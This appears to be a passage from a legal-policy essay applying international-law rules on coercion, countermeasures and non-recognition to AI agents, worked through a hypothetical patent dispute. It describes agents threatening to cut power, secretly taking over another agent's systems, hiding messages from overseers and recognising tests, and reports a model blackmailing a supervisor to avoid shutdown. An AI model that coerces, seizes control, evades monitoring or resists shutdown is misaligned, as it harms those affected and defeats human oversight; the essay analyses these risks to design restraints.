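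Suppose, for illustration, that trade is worth 10 a year to the AI system and that each year there is a 95% chance it will continue into the next. The expected value of trade is then 10 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 200. If attacking people and taking their resources is worth 150, the system does better by trading. If the chance of continuing falls to 90%, trade is worth only 100 and attacking becomes the better option. Peace can therefore depend heavily on a small change in the system's trust that trade will continue. Even when trade is worth 200, a system that expects people to attack may prefer to strike first.

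A deeper problem is that people must have enough to offer. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at every task gains by leaving some tasks to others. An AI system's time may be so valuable that the system gains by paying people to do less valuable work. This is a good argument that trade could continue, but it doesn't show that trade would be worth more to the system than an attack. The system might gain something by hiring people but much more by taking the land and electricity they use.

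Kolt worries instead that agents could use their rights against human interests, as companies have used theirs to influence the law. The danger is particularly clear for economic threats. An agent that owned power stations and could choose its customers would have the kind of leverage State A has over B's oil, and the law would protect it. Anyone who wants to give AI systems property rights therefore also needs a rule on economic coercion.

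Courts would also have to know which agent they were dealing with, since one program can run as thousands of copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an A-corp for identifying AI agents and holding them liable. To answer the objection that software cannot fear a penalty, the paper defines agents by their behaviour, as systems that act in complex ways to bring about particular results. A fine could presumably affect such a system by taking away resources it would have used, whether or not it felt anything.

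### A dispute over a patent

The following example is the author's own analysis, and no court has decided a case like it. Agents A and B have state-like power, and each works for a company. A wants a patent that B's company owns and is free to keep. A supplies electricity to B's data centres and has no contractual or other duty to continue.

Three possible rules follow from the thresholds that Milanovic discusses for states:

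- The force-only rule forbids causing, or threatening to cause, damage comparable to that of an armed attack.
- The rights rule forbids dictating B's protected choices by violating its legal rights or threatening to.
- The severity rule forbids dictating those choices through severe harm, even if the harm would otherwise be lawful.

The rights rule and the severity rule also cover the control model, in which A takes a choice away from B without demanding anything. Both rules have an exception for pressure that only makes B perform a duty it already has.

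| What agent A does | Force-only rule | Rights rule | Severity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threatens to disable B's servers unless it gets the patent | Forbidden if the damage would be grave enough | Forbidden | Forbidden if the harm would be severe |
| 2a. Threatens to stop 5% of B's power unless it gets the patent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2b. Threatens to stop 60% of B's power unless it gets the patent | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
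| 3. Threatens to stop 60% of B's power unless B pays an existing debt | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed under the exception |
| 4. Secretly takes control of B's systems and demands nothing | Allowed until it does grave damage | Forbidden | Forbidden once A can make B's important choices |

**The servers.** According to Buchan, a growing number of states accept that a cyber operation can be force without physical damage if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Buchan agrees, but would exclude minor harm. Disabling servers that run hospitals would probably count as force, while disabling a newsletter server would not. The rights rule avoids this question because A has no right to disable either kind of server. The exception does not apply, since B has no duty to give up the patent.

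The force-only and rights rules would let A cut off all of B's power, because doing so is not force and A never promised to keep supplying it. Only the severity rule distinguishes a 5% cut, which B can probably manage, from a 60% cut, which would stop most of its work. The percentage is only a rough guide. B might cope with the larger cut if it has generators, and the smaller one could be disastrous if it shut down the cooling system. The rule should therefore depend on how much of the lost power B can replace in time. An outsider may struggle to find this out, and B has reason to understate it.

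The rule is also easy to evade. Twelve copies of A could each supply 5% of B's power, and each could make a threat that the rule allows. If they are following one plan, the rule should add their threats together. Article 15 of the International Law Commission's text does something similar for a series of acts by one state that are unlawful in combination. But someone would first have to show that the twelve copies were acting as one, which is the kind of problem A-corps are meant to address.

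In the debt case, B is obliged to pay what it owes, so A is not dictating a protected choice. The exception changes the result only under the severity rule, because the other two rules already allow the threat. The exception depends on the debt being real, so the narrower version is safer here too. It requires B to admit the debt or an arbitrator to have confirmed it.

The exception would also let A cut off 60% of B's power over a single unpaid invoice. The proportionality limit on countermeasures would not apply, so a rule for agents should add a proportionality limit to the exception. The exception also should not let A threaten the servers to collect the debt, just as a state may not threaten force as a countermeasure.

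**The takeover.** A has made no threat, because B does not know about the takeover. Buchan reads state practice to mean that placing software capable of an attack in another state's networks is not a use of force, so the force-only rule would probably not apply until A did serious damage. The rights rule applies as soon as A takes away B's control over a protected choice by breaking into its systems. The severity rule applies once A can, for example, transfer the patent itself. If A let B discover the intrusion, the takeover could also become a veiled threat to disable the servers.

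The takeover may be the most important case for very capable agents, which might find it easier to take a choice away from someone than to bargain over it. That is a strong reason to prefer the rights rule to the force-only rule. But the rights rule allows the 60% threat, so it needs an additional rule for essential supplies that the target cannot replace.

### Where the comparison with states breaks down

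The rules between states are based on sovereign equality, which means that every state has the same basic legal rights whatever its size. Applying this principle to agents would be dangerous. If an agent had protected choices of its own, "change your plans or we will switch you off" would be a threat of severe harm intended to dictate one of those choices. The severity rule would then forbid people from using their most important safeguard.

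The patent example avoids this because the protected choice belongs to B's company, not to agent B. A workable rule would have to do the same, so that it restrained agents from making threats without protecting the agents from lawful shutdown. But agents would gain little from such a rule. Salib and Goldstein would object that an agent with nothing to gain from the legal order has no reason to support it, which is a fair objection if the agent is already too powerful to switch off.

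Reciprocity is also weaker between agents than between states. A state may keep a rule because it expects to deal with its neighbours for decades and wants them to keep it too. A company may replace an agent after a few months, and punishing one copy may not deter the others. Unlike governments, agents can be copied, so an extortionist with access to one copy could try thousands of threats on it in private, then use the most effective one on the rest. Kolt similarly argues that agents built on the same few underlying models may share flaws. Reciprocity will probably work better if companies and governments bear the consequences of their agents' actions, because they last longer than the agents do.

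Self-help would be riskier because agents act so quickly. States normally make a demand and offer talks before taking countermeasures, which gives governments time to discover a mistake. Two agents could complete these steps in seconds and retaliate against each other before any person had read the first demand. In Payne's simulated crises, no model told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental.

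A rule for agents could require a pause and a person's approval before any retaliation that would be hard to reverse. The pause would do little harm in a dispute over a debt. During an attack on B's servers it could do great harm, so the agent would need to be free to block the attack at once, but not to disable A's servers in return.

The law between states carries over fairly well to veiled threats by AI agents, because a test of what a reasonable target would expect does not depend on whether the agent has intentions. Investigators might also have better evidence than they do with governments. The Suriname tribunal had to rely on what witnesses remembered about a radio call. With an AI agent, an investigator could give a copy the same instructions many times and see what it did when the target refused. The results would not be conclusive, since the copy might recognise the test. Agents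 might also hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, a risk that *Treaty-Following AI* mentions. A threat could then reach agent B without anyone at B's company knowing.

The most helpful difference between states and agents is that developers can train agents to follow a rule before giving them any power. A developer can put an agent through thousands of simulated crises, and retrain it or refuse to deploy it if it makes unlawful threats. Nobody could do this with a foreign government before it took office.

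This method is promising but not yet reliable. Just Security cites Anthropic's report that its 2025 model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that several leading models did similar things in tests, often despite direct commands not to. A command is weaker than training, and those models are now old, but restraint can also vary with the situation, as GPT-5.2's did when Payne's games had a deadline.

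An agent trained never to make threats would be an easy target for one that did. The symmetry rule helps because it would still let B warn that it will defend its servers. B needs that option because A's developer may not have trained A to follow the same rule.

Developers could also train agents to keep others from profiting from threats, as states have tried to do by refusing to recognise conquests. Article 41 of the International Law Commission's text forbids states to recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that allow no exceptions. In the patent dispute, if A had obtained the patent by threatening B's servers, other agents could refuse to pay A royalties and the patent office could refuse to register the transfer. This might work better for patents than it has for land, because a patent is worth very little if nobody will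 enforce it, whereas Japan could use Manchuria without foreign recognition.
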